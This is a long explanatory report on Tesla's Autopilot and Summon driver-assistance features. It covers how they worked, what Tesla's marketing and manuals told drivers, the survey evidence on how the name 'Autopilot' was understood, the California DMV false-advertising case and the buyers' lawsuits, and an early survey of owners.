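# Tesla Autopilot and Summon in Real-World Use: What Drivers Were Told, What They Did, and What It Shows About Designing Driver Assistance

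## What Autopilot and Summon did and what they required of the driver

Autopilot is Tesla's name for a package of driver-assistance features. The first version, released in October 2015, kept a car centred in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle in front while the driver supervised. Summon, released in January 2016, moves the car slowly into or out of a parking space with nobody inside, while the owner stands nearby with a phone or a key. Both features left a person responsible for watching the car and stepping in when it went wrong, so neither made the car self-driving. Much of what researchers, regulators and crash investigators have since learned is about how well people did this.

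### How Autopilot steered and kept its distance

Tesla began installing the hardware a year before it had the software to use it. *Tesla introduces Autopilot Version 7.0* (Bowers, 2015) reports that from October 2014 the Model S saloon carried a forward radar, a forward-looking camera, digitally controlled brakes and 12 ultrasonic sensors that reached about 16 feet around the car. According to Electronic Design, the car combined data from a Mobileye camera system with data from a Bosch radar. The camera system could also report problems such as a blocked view, poor focus or blinding sun.

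The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, investigated the system after a fatal crash in 2016. According to its closing report, *ODI Resume* (2017), the camera's Mobileye chip classified targets with the help of a large set of images of the rear ends of vehicles. This suits motorways, where drivers mostly see the vehicles ahead from behind. The chip could recognise an unusual shape late or not at all.

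Two functions did most of the driving. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control held the speed the driver chose. When the radar and camera detected a slower vehicle in the same lane, the car slowed down and kept a gap that the driver set as a time rather than a distance. According to a 2017 report on the same crash by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major US transport accidents, cruise control worked from 18 mph, or from lower speeds behind another vehicle. It could brake at up to 0.5 g, which is firm but well short of an emergency stop on a dry road.

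Autosteer, the lane-centring function, worked only together with cruise control. The driver turned it on by pulling the cruise lever twice quickly, and the car then steered by the lane markings and any vehicle directly ahead. A steering-wheel icon on the instrument panel was grey when Autosteer was available and blue when it was active. Pressing the brake turned off both functions, while turning the wheel turned off Autosteer but left cruise control on.

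Drivers could switch on Autosteer almost anywhere with visible lane markings, and NHTSA found that the system did not block its use on any type of road. The European edition of Tesla's *Model S Software Release Notes v7.1* (2016) announced that Autosteer's speed would be capped at 10 km/h above the speed limit (5 mph in the United States) on residential roads and roads without a centre divider. If the car could not detect a speed limit, the cap was 45 mph. Autosteer ran at up to 90 mph on roads that Tesla's map data classed as suitable.

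The third function, Auto Lane Change, moved the car one lane over when the driver signalled. According to Tesla's *Model S Owner's Manual*, it required Autosteer to be active, a speed of at least 30 mph, a clear camera view, and no vehicle within range of the ultrasonic sensors. Midway across, the camera also had to detect the far marking of the new lane. If it could not, the car cancelled both the lane change and Autosteer, and the driver had to take the wheel at once with the car between lanes.

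The driver still had to check that the move was safe, and Tesla warned that the system could miss fast vehicles coming up from behind. The ultrasonic sensors' 16-foot range largely explains the warning, since a car closing at 30 mph covers that distance in little more than a third of a second.

### How Summon moved the car

Tesla released Summon over the weekend of 9 and 10 January 2016 as a beta, meaning it was still being tested. InsideEVs' *Tesla Model S Gets Software Update 7.1* (2016) reproduced the company's announcement under the title "Summon Your Tesla from Your Phone". Owners could also use the key. According to Digital Trends, they lined the car up with a space no more than 39 feet away, got out, stood within 10 feet of the car, held down the key's centre button until the hazard lights flashed, and pressed a second button to start the car moving. Korosec (2016), in *Tesla*, wrote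 that an owner using the phone pressed a button in an app and watched the car park itself.

The first version of Summon moved the car forwards or backwards using only its ultrasonic sensors. The car shifted into Park when the sensors detected an obstacle or it had travelled 39 feet. It could move slightly to one side to avoid an obstacle but could not drive around it. It could also open and close a garage door through HomeLink, a built-in remote control, and come back out along the same path on command.

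A later edition of the manual describes a setting that made even the button press unnecessary. The owner could double-press the Park control and get out, and the car would then start parking on its own.

### Who does what at Level 2

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (full). A Tesla operated at Level 1 with only cruise control on, and at Level 2, or partial automation, when Autosteer was also on. At Level 2, the car controls both steering and speed, while the human watches the road and stays responsible.

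A driver on a three-lane motorway has Autopilot set to 70 mph. When the car comes up behind a lorry doing 60, it slows to 60, keeps its distance and follows the curve of the lane without help. The driver decides to overtake, checks the mirror, sees a motorcycle coming up fast and waits for it to pass before signalling. The car then changes lane and accelerates back to 70. A mile later a row of cones closes the lane, but the old lane markings run straight on beneath them. At Level 2 the driver has to see the cones, work out that the markings are now wrong and take the wheel, even if the car gives no warning.

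At Level 3, the car would have to recognise that it could not handle the roadworks and give the driver time to take over. The driver could look away until the car asked them to take over. At Level 4, the car would have to get through the roadworks or stop safely by itself, if it was within its operational design domain (the roads, speeds and conditions it was designed for).

| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
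|---|---|---|---|
| Steering and speed | Car | Car | Car |
| Watching the road | Driver | Car | Car |
| Acting when the system reaches a limit | Driver, perhaps with no warning | Driver, after a request from the car | Car |

The driver's physical work therefore changes a good deal between Levels 1 and 2, but the duty to watch does not change until Level 3. In *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*, a study of drivers using Autopilot on public roads, Banks, Eriksson and colleagues object that the SAE scale never spells out what a driver may and may not do at each level. They distinguish between drivers who are driving, monitoring or doing neither. Level 2 is safe only if people move back and forth between driving and monitoring, and they worry that a car that steers well will encourage people to do neither.

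Summon fits this scheme awkwardly because the supervisor stands outside the car, without pedals or a steering wheel, and the only useful thing they can do is stop it.

### What Tesla told owners to do

Tesla's launch announcement, quoted by GPS World, described the driver as "still responsible for, and ultimately in control of, the car". People dispute whether the name "Autopilot" suggested otherwise. The detailed rules were in the owner's manual, where the NTSB counted 16 warnings and four cautions in ten pages on driver assistance.

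The 2016 manual told drivers, "You must keep your hands on the steering wheel at all times." It restricted Autosteer to "a fully attentive driver" who was always ready to take immediate action, and ruled out using it on city streets, in construction zones or anywhere cyclists or pedestrians might be present. Cruise control was meant for dry, straight roads such as motorways. Before signalling a lane change, the driver had to check blind spots, lane markings and the surrounding road.

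The rule about roads was less clear than the rest. One passage allowed Autosteer on "highways and limited-access roads", while another referred to highways where entry and exit ramps limit access. The first wording seems to permit ordinary main roads with side turnings, which can also be called highways in American usage, but the second seems to exclude them. NTSB board member Christopher Hart called the warning ambiguous in a statement attached to the crash report.

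Tesla's original rules for Summon came with the January 2016 update. Owners had to stay close to the car, monitor it continuously, keep control of it and use the feature only on private property, according to release notes quoted by Jason Hahn in Digital Trends. SiliconANGLE's *How to use Tesla's new Summon mode to park itself* (2016) added that the driveway should be flat.

The fullest instructions are in an edition of the manual that mentions a lockout Tesla introduced in September 2016, so it dates from that month or later. In it, Tesla narrowed "private property" to private residential property with familiar and predictable surroundings. Tesla also warned that the car could not detect objects lower than its front panel, very narrow objects such as bicycles, or anything hanging from a ceiling. To stop the car, the owner could press any button on the key, use the app or press a door handle.

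The car showed drivers the main warnings, so they didn't need to open the manual to see them. According to NHTSA, a user agreement appeared before the first use of Autosteer, and a message at every activation told the driver to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. Regular users had therefore very likely seen the rule about hands.

The NTSB separates hard constraints, which the software imposed, from soft constraints, which were written cautions. The seat belt requirement and speed caps were hard constraints, while the ban on using Autopilot on city streets was a soft one. The rule that drivers keep their hands on the wheel fell in between, because the car detected hands only through slight turning force on the wheel and allowed long gaps before warning the driver. In version 7.1, the software of early 2016, the first warning came after one to five minutes without detected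 hands at speeds above 45 mph. At lower speeds there was normally no warning, except on sharper curves. Tesla later shortened some of these intervals and added lockouts.

### Features that arrived overnight

Most early users bought a car with the sensors and received Autopilot later as a download. CAR magazine's *Look, no hands! Tesla's Autopilot mode is here* (2015) reported that version 7.0 was released on 14 October 2015 to as many as 60,000 Model S owners. That figure must be an upper limit on the number who gained Autopilot because, as Quartz noted, every Model S would receive the update but only those sold since September 2014 had the necessary equipment. Owners in Europe and Asia had to wait for regulatory approval.

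NHTSA (2018) traced the history of the Model S in the Florida crash that both agencies investigated. Its owner bought it new in August 2015. It gained Autosteer in October and the latest build of version 7.1 the following April, so its behaviour changed at least twice within eight months under the same driver. Some of the changes were subtle. For example, after version 7.1, a car that turned onto a road without a centre divider slowed down by itself, even if the driver raised the set speed.

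Autopilot and Summon came with no required course or test. Banks and colleagues gave their participants only a short introduction to the controls, reasoning that Tesla's customers got no additional training at the point of sale either. But one driver told the NTSB after a 2018 crash that a salesman at a Tesla dealership had shown him how to use the system, although he had bought his car privately and never read the manual. Dikmen (2017) surveyed Tesla drivers in *Investigating Driver Experience and Augmented Reality Head-Up Displays in Autonomous Vehicles* and found that they tended to skip the manual and look online.

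### Some terms from human-factors research

Human-factors researchers study how people work with machines, and they had names for the likely problems long before Tesla released Autopilot.

In their 2004 review *Trust in Automation*, John Lee and Katrina See call trust calibrated when it matches what a system can do. A driver who lets Autosteer handle a well-marked motorway and takes over before the roadworks has calibrated trust. This is hard to acquire because drivers see the system work for hundreds of uneventful miles and perhaps only once see it reach its limits.

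In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley described the misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Misuse is relying on automation for more than it was designed to do, as when a driver reads messages while Autosteer holds the lane. Disuse is neglecting automation that would help, as when a driver gets one false collision warning and never turns the cruise control on again. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a task without enough thought for the person left in charge of it.

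Mode confusion means believing the car is in one state when it is in another. Autopilot made this easy because accidentally nudging the wheel switched off Autosteer but not cruise control, so the car still held its speed and felt automated while nobody was steering. Banks and colleagues recorded unnoticed nudges of this kind. Tesla had foreseen the problem. According to NHTSA, one of its countermeasures was an alarm that warned the driver to take over immediately if the car crossed a lane line within 40 seconds of such an override with no hands detected on the wheel.

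Situation awareness is knowing what is around the car, what it means and what is about to happen. When brake lights come on three cars ahead, a driver with situation awareness sees them, understands that a queue is forming and expects the van alongside to cut in. A driver who has just looked up from a phone may see the same brake lights but need several seconds to work out the rest.

People are poor at watching for rare events over long periods, which is a problem for Level 2 systems in general. Banks and colleagues call humans "notoriously inefficient" at it and regard the monitoring role as the largest problem in how vehicle automation divides the work. Improving the system may not help. Citing earlier experiments by Parasuraman and others, they argue that people watch a machine less closely as it comes to seem more reliable. A driver may therefore be less alert with a Level 2 system that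 fails every few months than with one that fails every ten minutes.

### Product names, 2014 to 2026

- October 2014: Tesla starts building cars with the first set of Autopilot sensors.
- October 2015: version 7.0 brings Autosteer and Auto Lane Change.
- January 2016: version 7.1 brings Summon and the speed caps on restricted roads.
- September 2016: version 8.0 changes the hands-on warnings and adds a lockout.
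- October 2016: Tesla switches to new hardware (HW2). These cars at first do less than the older ones. Wikipedia's *Tesla Autopilot* dates their first Autosteer to early 2017, and Fortune (2017) reports further features in version 8.1 that March. The package for them is Enhanced Autopilot, whose main promised feature is Navigate on Autopilot, which guides the car from on-ramp to off-ramp.
- April 2019: Autopilot becomes standard equipment. Drivers can now let the car change lanes without confirming each move, though Tesla, as Autoblog (2019) reports, stresses that this "does not make a car autonomous".
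- September 2019: Smart Summon drives the car across a car park to its owner.
- October 2020: a first group of customers gets Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, which adds city streets.
- 2024: FSD becomes "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Actually Smart Summon replaces Smart Summon, and in Tesla's *Summon* manual page the original straight-line feature has become "Dumb Summon".
- 2026: Tesla sells FSD (Supervised) by subscription. In Britain Tesla lists a package called "Tesla Assisted Driving Basic" alongside Autopilot, and Navigate on Autopilot is now "Navigate on Autosteer". In September Gear Live (2026) covers version 14.3.9 of FSD (Supervised), with the driver still responsible at all times.

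## What the name and the advertising led people to expect

Buyers usually heard the name "Autopilot" well before they saw the owner's manual, and Dikmen's survey suggests that many drivers never read the manual. Tesla's written instructions were strict about keeping hands on the wheel and paying attention. Some of its publicity was equally careful, but some described a car that needed no driver. Those passages mostly concerned a future product that Tesla sold separately as Full Self-Driving (FSD). Regulators, judges and survey researchers have since tried to establish what ordinary buyers took "Autopilot" to mean and whether they distinguished it from FSD.

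### What Tesla claimed, and for which product

Tesla runs no television or magazine campaigns and sells only through its own website and sales centres, according to *In re Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation* (2025), an order by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in a lawsuit by Tesla buyers. Tesla reaches customers through that website, YouTube, newsletters, sales events and the personal Twitter account of its chief executive, Elon Musk. The court found that the website's Autopilot page was the main source of detailed marketing information, and typically the only written one. A few lines on that page therefore mattered more than they would have at a company with brochures and television advertisements.

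At the launch in October 2015, Tesla's public statements, like its instructions, left the driver responsible for the car. Other descriptions were looser. CAR magazine put "Look, no hands!" in its headline, and Tesla's own staff could be careless too. *Keeping the Driver in the Loop*, a review of the ethics of partial automation by Banks, Shaw and Large, repeats human-factors researcher Mica Endsley's recollection that a Tesla service representative told her the automated systems were 100% reliable. That was one conversation, and nobody knows how many buyers heard something similar.

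Musk was bolder about Summon. The version that owners downloaded on its release in January 2016 could move a car 39 feet. That month, he tweeted that in two years "summon should work anywhere connected by land & not blocked by borders", giving the example of an owner in Los Angeles whose car was in New York.

Tesla made its largest claims in October 2016, when it switched to its second generation of hardware. On 19 October, Musk told a press conference that every car leaving the factory now had the hardware for Level 5, or full automation. Tesla repeated the claim on its website, adding that the cars would drive at a safety level "substantially greater than that of a human driver". The statement stayed on the Autopilot page until August 2024.

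Read literally, this was a claim about cameras and computers. It left open when, or whether, Tesla would write software that could use them.

At about the same time, Tesla put a video on its website that showed one of its cars driving itself. Tesla stated in the voice-over that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons" and was not driving. The video advertised the self-driving that Tesla planned to sell, and the Autopilot in customers' cars could not do what it showed. But the statement about legal reasons is very hard to reconcile with the manual, which required the driver to catch the system's mistakes. A viewer who believed the video could reasonably conclude that the hands-on rule was a legal formality.

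Musk also promised a demonstration. At the October press conference he said that by the end of 2017 a Tesla would drive from Los Angeles to New York without "a single touch". In May 2017 he tweeted that the plan was still on and that any car built since the previous October would be able to make the trip. In May 2019 he wrote that Tesla could have "gamed an LA/NY Autopilot journey" the year before, using the name of the supervised product for a trip that was supposed to need no supervision. He added that when the company did it, every FSD owner would be able to do it too. Tesla does not dispute that it has yet to deliver this ability.

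The most disputed passage came later, when Tesla wrote on its website that "the system" was designed to make short and long trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The adjacent text promised that owners would only need to get in and tell the car where to go, and that if they said nothing, the car would check their calendar. Some accounts treat these lines as claims about Autopilot, and the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV accuses Tesla of falsely advertising Autopilot and Full Self-Driving features* (2022) places the calendar passage on the website's Autopilot page. *Tesla Falsely Advertises Autopilot, Full Self-Driving Tech* (Stumpf, 2022) points out that both lines came under the heading "Full Self-Driving Capability". Both descriptions are right, since the Full Self-Driving text was on the Autopilot page.

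The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers in the state, dates the "no action required" wording from May 2021. It opened its investigation that month, so the date may mark the start of the period its charges cover rather than when the wording first appeared.

| Date | Claim | Product | What Tesla required of the person in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | The driver remains responsible for the car | Autopilot | Hands on the wheel, full attention |
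| January 2016 | In two years a car could come from New York to Los Angeles | Future Summon | Stay close and watch the car, on private property |
| October 2016 | New cars have the hardware for Level 5 | Future FSD | Hands on the wheel, full attention |
| October 2016 | The person in the seat is there for legal reasons (video) | Future FSD | Hands on the wheel, full attention |
| October 2016 to May 2019 | A Tesla will soon cross the country by itself | Future FSD | Hands on the wheel, full attention |
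| From May 2021 (the DMV's date) | Trips with "no action required" | FSD Capability | "Active driver supervision" |

The words in the last cell come from Tesla's own website, where the company also wrote that the features then available "do not make the vehicle autonomous". Someone reading the page to learn about Autopilot would still have read first about a car that drove itself and then about a car that had to be supervised, and would have had to work out which sentences applied to the car on sale.

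Musk's 2016 claim that Tesla's hardware was sufficient for Level 5 looks weaker now. Tesla has since fitted two generations of more powerful computers, as well as better cameras. In 2024 Musk told investors that the company would have to upgrade the third-generation computer for people who had bought FSD, even though that computer was newer than the one he had called sufficient in 2016.

### What people infer from a name

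None of this shows what buyers believed. The most direct evidence on the name comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US motor insurers. IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) describes a survey that asked more than 2,000 drivers about the names of five Level 2 systems then on sale: Tesla's Autopilot, BMW's Driving Assistant Plus, Nissan's ProPilot Assist, Cadillac's Super Cruise, and Audi and Acura's Traffic Jam Assist. The drivers were given only the names, without the brands. For two of the five systems, chosen at random, each driver said whether various things would be safe to do while using the system.

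Of those asked about Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. No more than 33% thought so for any other name. People asked about Autopilot were also substantially more likely to think it safe to look at the scenery, read a book, text or talk on a mobile phone. Six per cent thought a nap would be fine, compared with 3% for the other names.

The difference is too large to be chance. If the random assignment was even, about 800 people judged each name, so the sampling error on the 48% is about three or four percentage points, while the gap to the next name was 15 points. The nap figures deserve less weight because a few respondents to any survey answer carelessly or as a joke, and they may account for most of the 3% who would sleep while using a system with "Assist" in its name.

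Cadillac's result shows that people's answers had little to do with how the systems actually worked. Super Cruise was the only one of the five that did not warn drivers for taking their hands off the wheel, because it used a camera to check where they were looking. Yet according to InsideEVs' *IIHS*, a news report on the survey, only 27% thought hands-off driving would be safe with it. That was well below the figure for a system whose manual prohibited hands-off driving.

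An earlier study offers a possible reason. In *What's in a Name*, Abraham, Seppelt and colleagues (2017) asked people online how much automation they would expect from the names of driver-assistance features. Respondents associated names containing "Cruise" with lower levels of automation, presumably because people have long known that ordinary cruise control cannot steer. Some were unsure whether "Assist" meant that the system was assisting the driver or that the driver was assisting the system. So a modest name can also mislead, though probably less dangerously.

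Using a real product name in such surveys is a problem because respondents may already know it. By 2019 Autopilot had been in the news for more than three years, and many people would have thought of a Tesla even with the word "Tesla" hidden. Some of the 48% may have been remembering videos of Tesla drivers with their hands in their laps. The survey therefore measures what the name had come to mean by then, partly through publicity, which is a little different from what it would suggest to someone hearing it for the first time.

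For *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), researchers at the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US road-safety charity, described the same Level 2 system to participants under two invented names. One group's introduction to "AutonoDrive" stressed what the system could do, while the other group's introduction to "DriveAssist" stressed its limits and the driver's duties. The AutonoDrive group expected the system to handle more situations and said they would be more willing to do other things while using it.

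The experiment changed the name and the introduction together, so nobody can tell how much of the effect came from the name. This may not matter much for judging Tesla, because buyers never saw the word "Autopilot" on its own either. They found roughly the same combination of an ambitious name and an ambitious description on the company's website.

All three studies recorded what people said they believed, which can differ from what they would do at 70 mph. People may call hands-off driving safe but be unwilling to try it, or call it unsafe and gradually start doing it after a month of uneventful commuting. Most people in the IIHS survey were also unlikely to own a Tesla, so they had probably never seen its on-screen warnings.

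In a 2020 interview that Stumpf quotes, Musk called the complaint about the name "idiotic", arguing that it assumes a newcomer would trust the car at once just because of the name. He has a point about newcomers, since many people are nervous the first time a car steers itself. But experience does not reliably correct a generous first impression, because most drives pass without incident. Banks, Shaw and Large argue that marketing shapes the driver's mental model, or working idea of what the system will do, and that a run of good experiences can then reinforce it. If they are right, the name matters most some weeks after purchase, when the driver is no longer nervous but has not yet seen the system fail.

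A second IIHS study from 2019 suggests that drivers cannot easily correct a wrong idea of the system by glancing at the dashboard. Eighty volunteers watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a 2017 Mercedes-Benz E-Class and said what its driver-assistance system was doing. Half had first received a brief introduction to the dashboard icons. Nearly everyone could tell when the cruise control had adjusted its speed. Most, with or without the introduction, struggled when the system had not detected a vehicle ahead because it was still out of range. Most of the untrained group also had difficulty identifying when lane centring was inactive. The introduction helped with that, although those who had received it often could not explain why the system had stopped steering. The study tested status icons in a Mercedes, so it is not direct evidence about Tesla's written warnings.

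David Harkey, the president of IIHS, conceded that Tesla's manual was clear about keeping hands on the wheel, but said "that message clearly hasn't reached everybody". He wanted manufacturers to consider how people interpret the names of their systems.

### The California case

In their *Request for Investigation of Deceptive and Unfair Practices in Advertising and Marketing* (2019), the consumer groups Center for Auto Safety and Consumer Watchdog urged the head of the California DMV to investigate the marketing of Autopilot, including its name. They had made a similar request to the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, more than a year earlier.

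The DMV opened its investigation in May 2021. The Los Angeles Times reported in August 2022 that the department had filed two complaints on 28 July, one against Tesla's licence to make cars and one against its licence to sell them. The DMV's own announcements, however, date its accusations to November 2023. Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023) largely resolves the discrepancy by reporting that the department filed the original complaint in July 2022, spent the next year on research, and made a further filing on 20 November 2023. Both dates belong to one case. The complaint that Stumpf reproduced in August 2022 is numbered 21-02189, which is also one of the two case numbers on the final decision.

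The DMV objected to the two product names and to the two website passages about trips without a driver. It acknowledged Tesla's disclaimer but argued that the disclaimer made matters worse, because a statement that contradicts a misleading label is itself misleading and "does not cure the violation".

Tesla had several replies, and they are of very uneven quality.

Tesla's best defence of the name is that an aircraft's autopilot does much of the flying while a pilot remains in charge. Electrek's *FSD false advertising case* reports that the company has long made this argument. The description of aviation is accurate, and in that sense "Autopilot" is a fair name for a Level 2 system. But airline pilots train for years, and at cruising altitude they usually have some time to work out what has gone wrong, whereas a driver behind a braking lorry has a second or two. The legal test is also what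 consumers would understand by the word, which depends on how many of them know what pilots do. The IIHS result suggests that about half of drivers thought the system would require less of them than an autopilot requires of a pilot.

Tesla also said it had told buyers about the limits. At a hearing on 7 June 2024, its lawyers pointed to numerous disclosures that the features require active supervision, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). Tesla did make such disclosures, and the on-screen message about hands is stronger evidence for Tesla than anything in the manual, because drivers could hardly avoid seeing it. But the message appeared after the purchase, so while it can make driving safer, it doesn't make the advertising more accurate.

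For FSD, the lawyers added that "capability" referred to what the cars would be able to do after future software updates. WardsAuto's *Tesla faces sales pause in California amid autonomous probe* reports a similar argument, that "self-driving" was "aspirational". Elsewhere Tesla argued that no reasonable person could take "Full Self-Driving" to mean that the car fully drives itself. These arguments are hard to reconcile, because a customer who paid thousands of dollars for a future capability presumably took the words more or less literally.

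Tesla's other arguments, made to the court in December 2023, did not depend on what buyers believed. It said that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had given "implicit approval" by not objecting, and that the state's advertising rules violated the First Amendment by restricting truthful speech. In June 2024 Juliet Cox, the administrative law judge, declined to dismiss the case before the DMV had presented its evidence.

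The hearing took place on 21–25 July 2025, and the judge issued a proposed decision on 20 November. According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the judge concluded that both "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and broke state law.

The judge's reasons differed for the two names. Electrek quotes the decision as calling "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". The judge objected to "Autopilot" because Tesla had deliberately used an ambiguous word, in "a long but unlawful tradition" of misleading consumers while keeping some deniability. The judge found that a reasonable person could believe a car on Autopilot did not need their constant, undivided attention. Tesla called the sentence about trips with no action required a statement of future intent, but the judge answered that Tesla had written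 it in the present tense.

In the finding on "Autopilot", the judge therefore accepted Tesla's aviation defence in part, agreeing that the word can mean what Tesla said it meant. Tesla lost because the word can also mean something else and the judge thought the company knew that.

Both sides presented survey evidence about what consumers understood. In Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*, Fred Lambert writes that a poll by Tesla's expert found roughly a third of buyers at least partly confused by the names about what the systems could do. Lambert is a fierce critic of Tesla on this subject, and "at least partly confused" could cover anything from mild doubt to a belief that the car needs no driver. Even so, a third is high for a poll that the defendant commissioned, and it is not far from what IIHS found when it asked a different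 group of people a different question.

The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days each. On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted the findings but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence, so the Fremont factory could keep operating, and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the term "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect.

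The DMV's two announcements give the period as 60 days. Several news reports give it as 90, including Condon (2026), in *California regulators decide not to suspend Tesla sales in the state*, but the DMV is the better authority. Sixty days from 16 December ended on 14 February, which also fits what happened next. The 90 days may include time for an appeal, since Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Faces California Sales Halt Over Marketing of Autopilot* (2025) described them as time to appeal or comply.

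Tesla complied. It had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and Electrek reports that in January 2026 it stopped offering Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada. On 17 February, California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) announced that Tesla would keep its licences and had stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing in California, a little over ten years after the first Autopilot software release.

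Tesla disputed the finding itself. In a complaint dated 13 February 2026, four days before the DMV's announcement, it asked the Superior Court of California to overturn the decision, which it called "factually wrong" and "legally flawed", according to ArcaMax. Its main factual argument is that the DMV never proved consumers were actually confused about whether the cars could safely drive without a human at the wheel.

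That argument does show a limit of the ruling as evidence. The judge decided what a reasonable person could believe, and regulators do not need to produce a driver who let go of the wheel because of an advertisement. The case also covered only marketing from May 2021 onwards, when FSD and Autopilot shared a web page. It did not examine how Tesla presented the first version of Autopilot in 2015, when FSD did not yet exist to be confused with it and Tesla's announcement was fairly sober. The finding about the name applies more easily to the early years than the findings about the website do, because the name had not changed.

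### The buyers' class action

Tesla buyers brought their own case in federal court over the 2016 hardware claim. Thomas LoSavio, the lead plaintiff, bought a new Model S and in early 2017 paid $5,000 for Enhanced Autopilot and $3,000 for FSD. He says he had seen the hardware claim on Tesla's website and in a newsletter, and expected the self-driving software within a year or two.

In August 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed certain California buyers who purchased FSD between October 2016 and July 2024 to sue as a group. To do so she had to decide whether practically all of them would have come across the same statement. Tesla produced web traffic figures showing, for example, that more than 11 million people visited its site in December 2019 but only about 14,000 opened the Autopilot page. Lin replied that most visitors to a car maker's website are not there to buy FSD, and that the relevant figure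 was the share of FSD buyers who had read the page. She thought it reasonable to infer that nearly everyone about to spend thousands of dollars would read the seller's description first.

She took the opposite view of the promised drive across America. Musk had made that promise four times, once at a press conference and three times on Twitter, and the 2017 tweet drew only about 300 engagements. The plaintiffs had no evidence that Tesla ever put the promise on its website, or of how many buyers had come across it in the news. This record does not show how many customers relied on Musk's most spectacular predictions, which are the ones critics tend to quote.

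Lin also excluded people who had bought only Enhanced Autopilot, because the plaintiffs' marketing expert had not explained why a claim about full self-driving would influence someone buying motorway assistance and parking features. The class action therefore provides little evidence of what ordinary Autopilot users expected from their cars.

Tesla argued that its manuals and contracts had made it "crystal clear" that the technology assisted drivers and did not replace them. Lin answered that those documents described what the car could do at the time, whereas the hardware claim was about what it would be able to do later. A customer could therefore believe both the disclaimers and the hardware claim.

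This reasoning helped the buyers in court, but it also makes it harder to draw a simple link between the advertising and dangerous driving. Someone who expected a self-driving car in 2018 might have understood that they did not have one in 2017 and watched the road accordingly. The advertising would then have cost them money without making them less careful. The line in the video about legal reasons is harder to dismiss, because it concerns why the driver was in the seat at all. The same is true of a sentence Tesla kept on its Autopilot page, which described self-driving as dependent on software validation and regulatory approval. Lin thought a jury could ask whether that wording lulled buyers into blaming regulators for the delay. The plaintiffs had evidence that Tesla never applied for approval to deploy a car at Level 3 or above in California. A driver who thinks the car lacks only regulatory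 approval has less reason to supervise it closely than one who thinks it might steer into a barrier.

According to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla’s Self-Driving Claims* (2026), three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled on 16 October 2026 that the buyers could no longer sue as a class. The judges found too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen before paying, and the plaintiffs could not show that every member of the group had been exposed to the statement. The judges did not decide whether the hardware claim was false, and the underlying lawsuit continues. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the drivers have asked the full court to take up the case and clarify the standard for class actions over deceptive advertising.

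Investors also failed with a separate complaint about the marketing. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025) reports that the Ninth Circuit rejected their claims in December 2025 and noted that Tesla had said its technology needed a "fully attentive driver". The court read Musk's safety claims as comparing drivers with and without the technology, which is a much weaker claim than saying the car drives better than a person. The warning about attentiveness had not protected Tesla before the DMV, but it helped in this case, which concerned statements to shareholders.

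### Germany and the rest of Europe

In 2020, Stumpf writes, a German judge banned Tesla from advertising its driver assistance in ways that implied the car was autonomous when the customer bought it, or that autonomous driving was already legal on German roads. The ban concerned what the advertising implied about the present, and Tesla later lost in California on the same point.

Tesla kept the FSD name in Europe for several more years. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, reports that the company renamed the product "Tesla Assisted Driving" there in October 2026, after Germany called the old name misleading. Tesla still calls it "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States.

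## What owners reported in surveys and interviews

In the first weeks after Tesla released Autopilot in October 2015, some owners posted videos of themselves with their hands off the wheel, and at least one filmed from the back seat with the driver's seat empty. Other clips showed the car swerving towards oncoming traffic. On a call with investors in early November, Musk called some of the videos crazy and said Tesla would add constraints. Tesla introduced the speed caps two months later, in version 7.1.

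The videos showed that some people misused Autopilot. But people tend to film what is unusual, so the clips gave little idea of what most owners did. Researchers had to survey and interview owners to learn that.

### A survey of owners in spring 2016

Dikmen and Catherine Burns, human-factors researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada, ran an online survey in April and May 2016, about six months after Autopilot came out and three or four months after Summon. They recruited 162 Tesla owners through forums and social media, and 121 completed the survey. Of those 121, 94.2% were male and 89.3% had been driving for more than ten years. Nearly all rated themselves above-average or expert computer users. Their average satisfaction with their cars was 4.91 out of 5.

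Of the 121 respondents, 109 had used Autopilot and 99 had used Summon. Among Autopilot users, 31% said they always used it and 58% said they often did, while about half of Summon users said they rarely used it.

The researchers asked whether the car had ever done anything unexpected or unusual on Autopilot. Of the 109 users, 68 (62.4%) said it had, and 15 of them could describe at least two events. They reported 91 cases in total, of which 74.4% were failures to detect the lane. In these cases, the car tried to follow an exit ramp, swerved when it lost the markings, or began to cross a lane line for no apparent reason, sometimes towards oncoming traffic. Another 15.6% involved speed, such as sudden braking or uncomfortable acceleration, mostly in heavy traffic. Almost all the drivers took over, and most switched Autopilot back on once they were past the problem.

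These failures fit how Autosteer worked. It followed lane markings and the vehicle directly ahead, so errors were predictable at an exit ramp where one marking curves away from the motorway.

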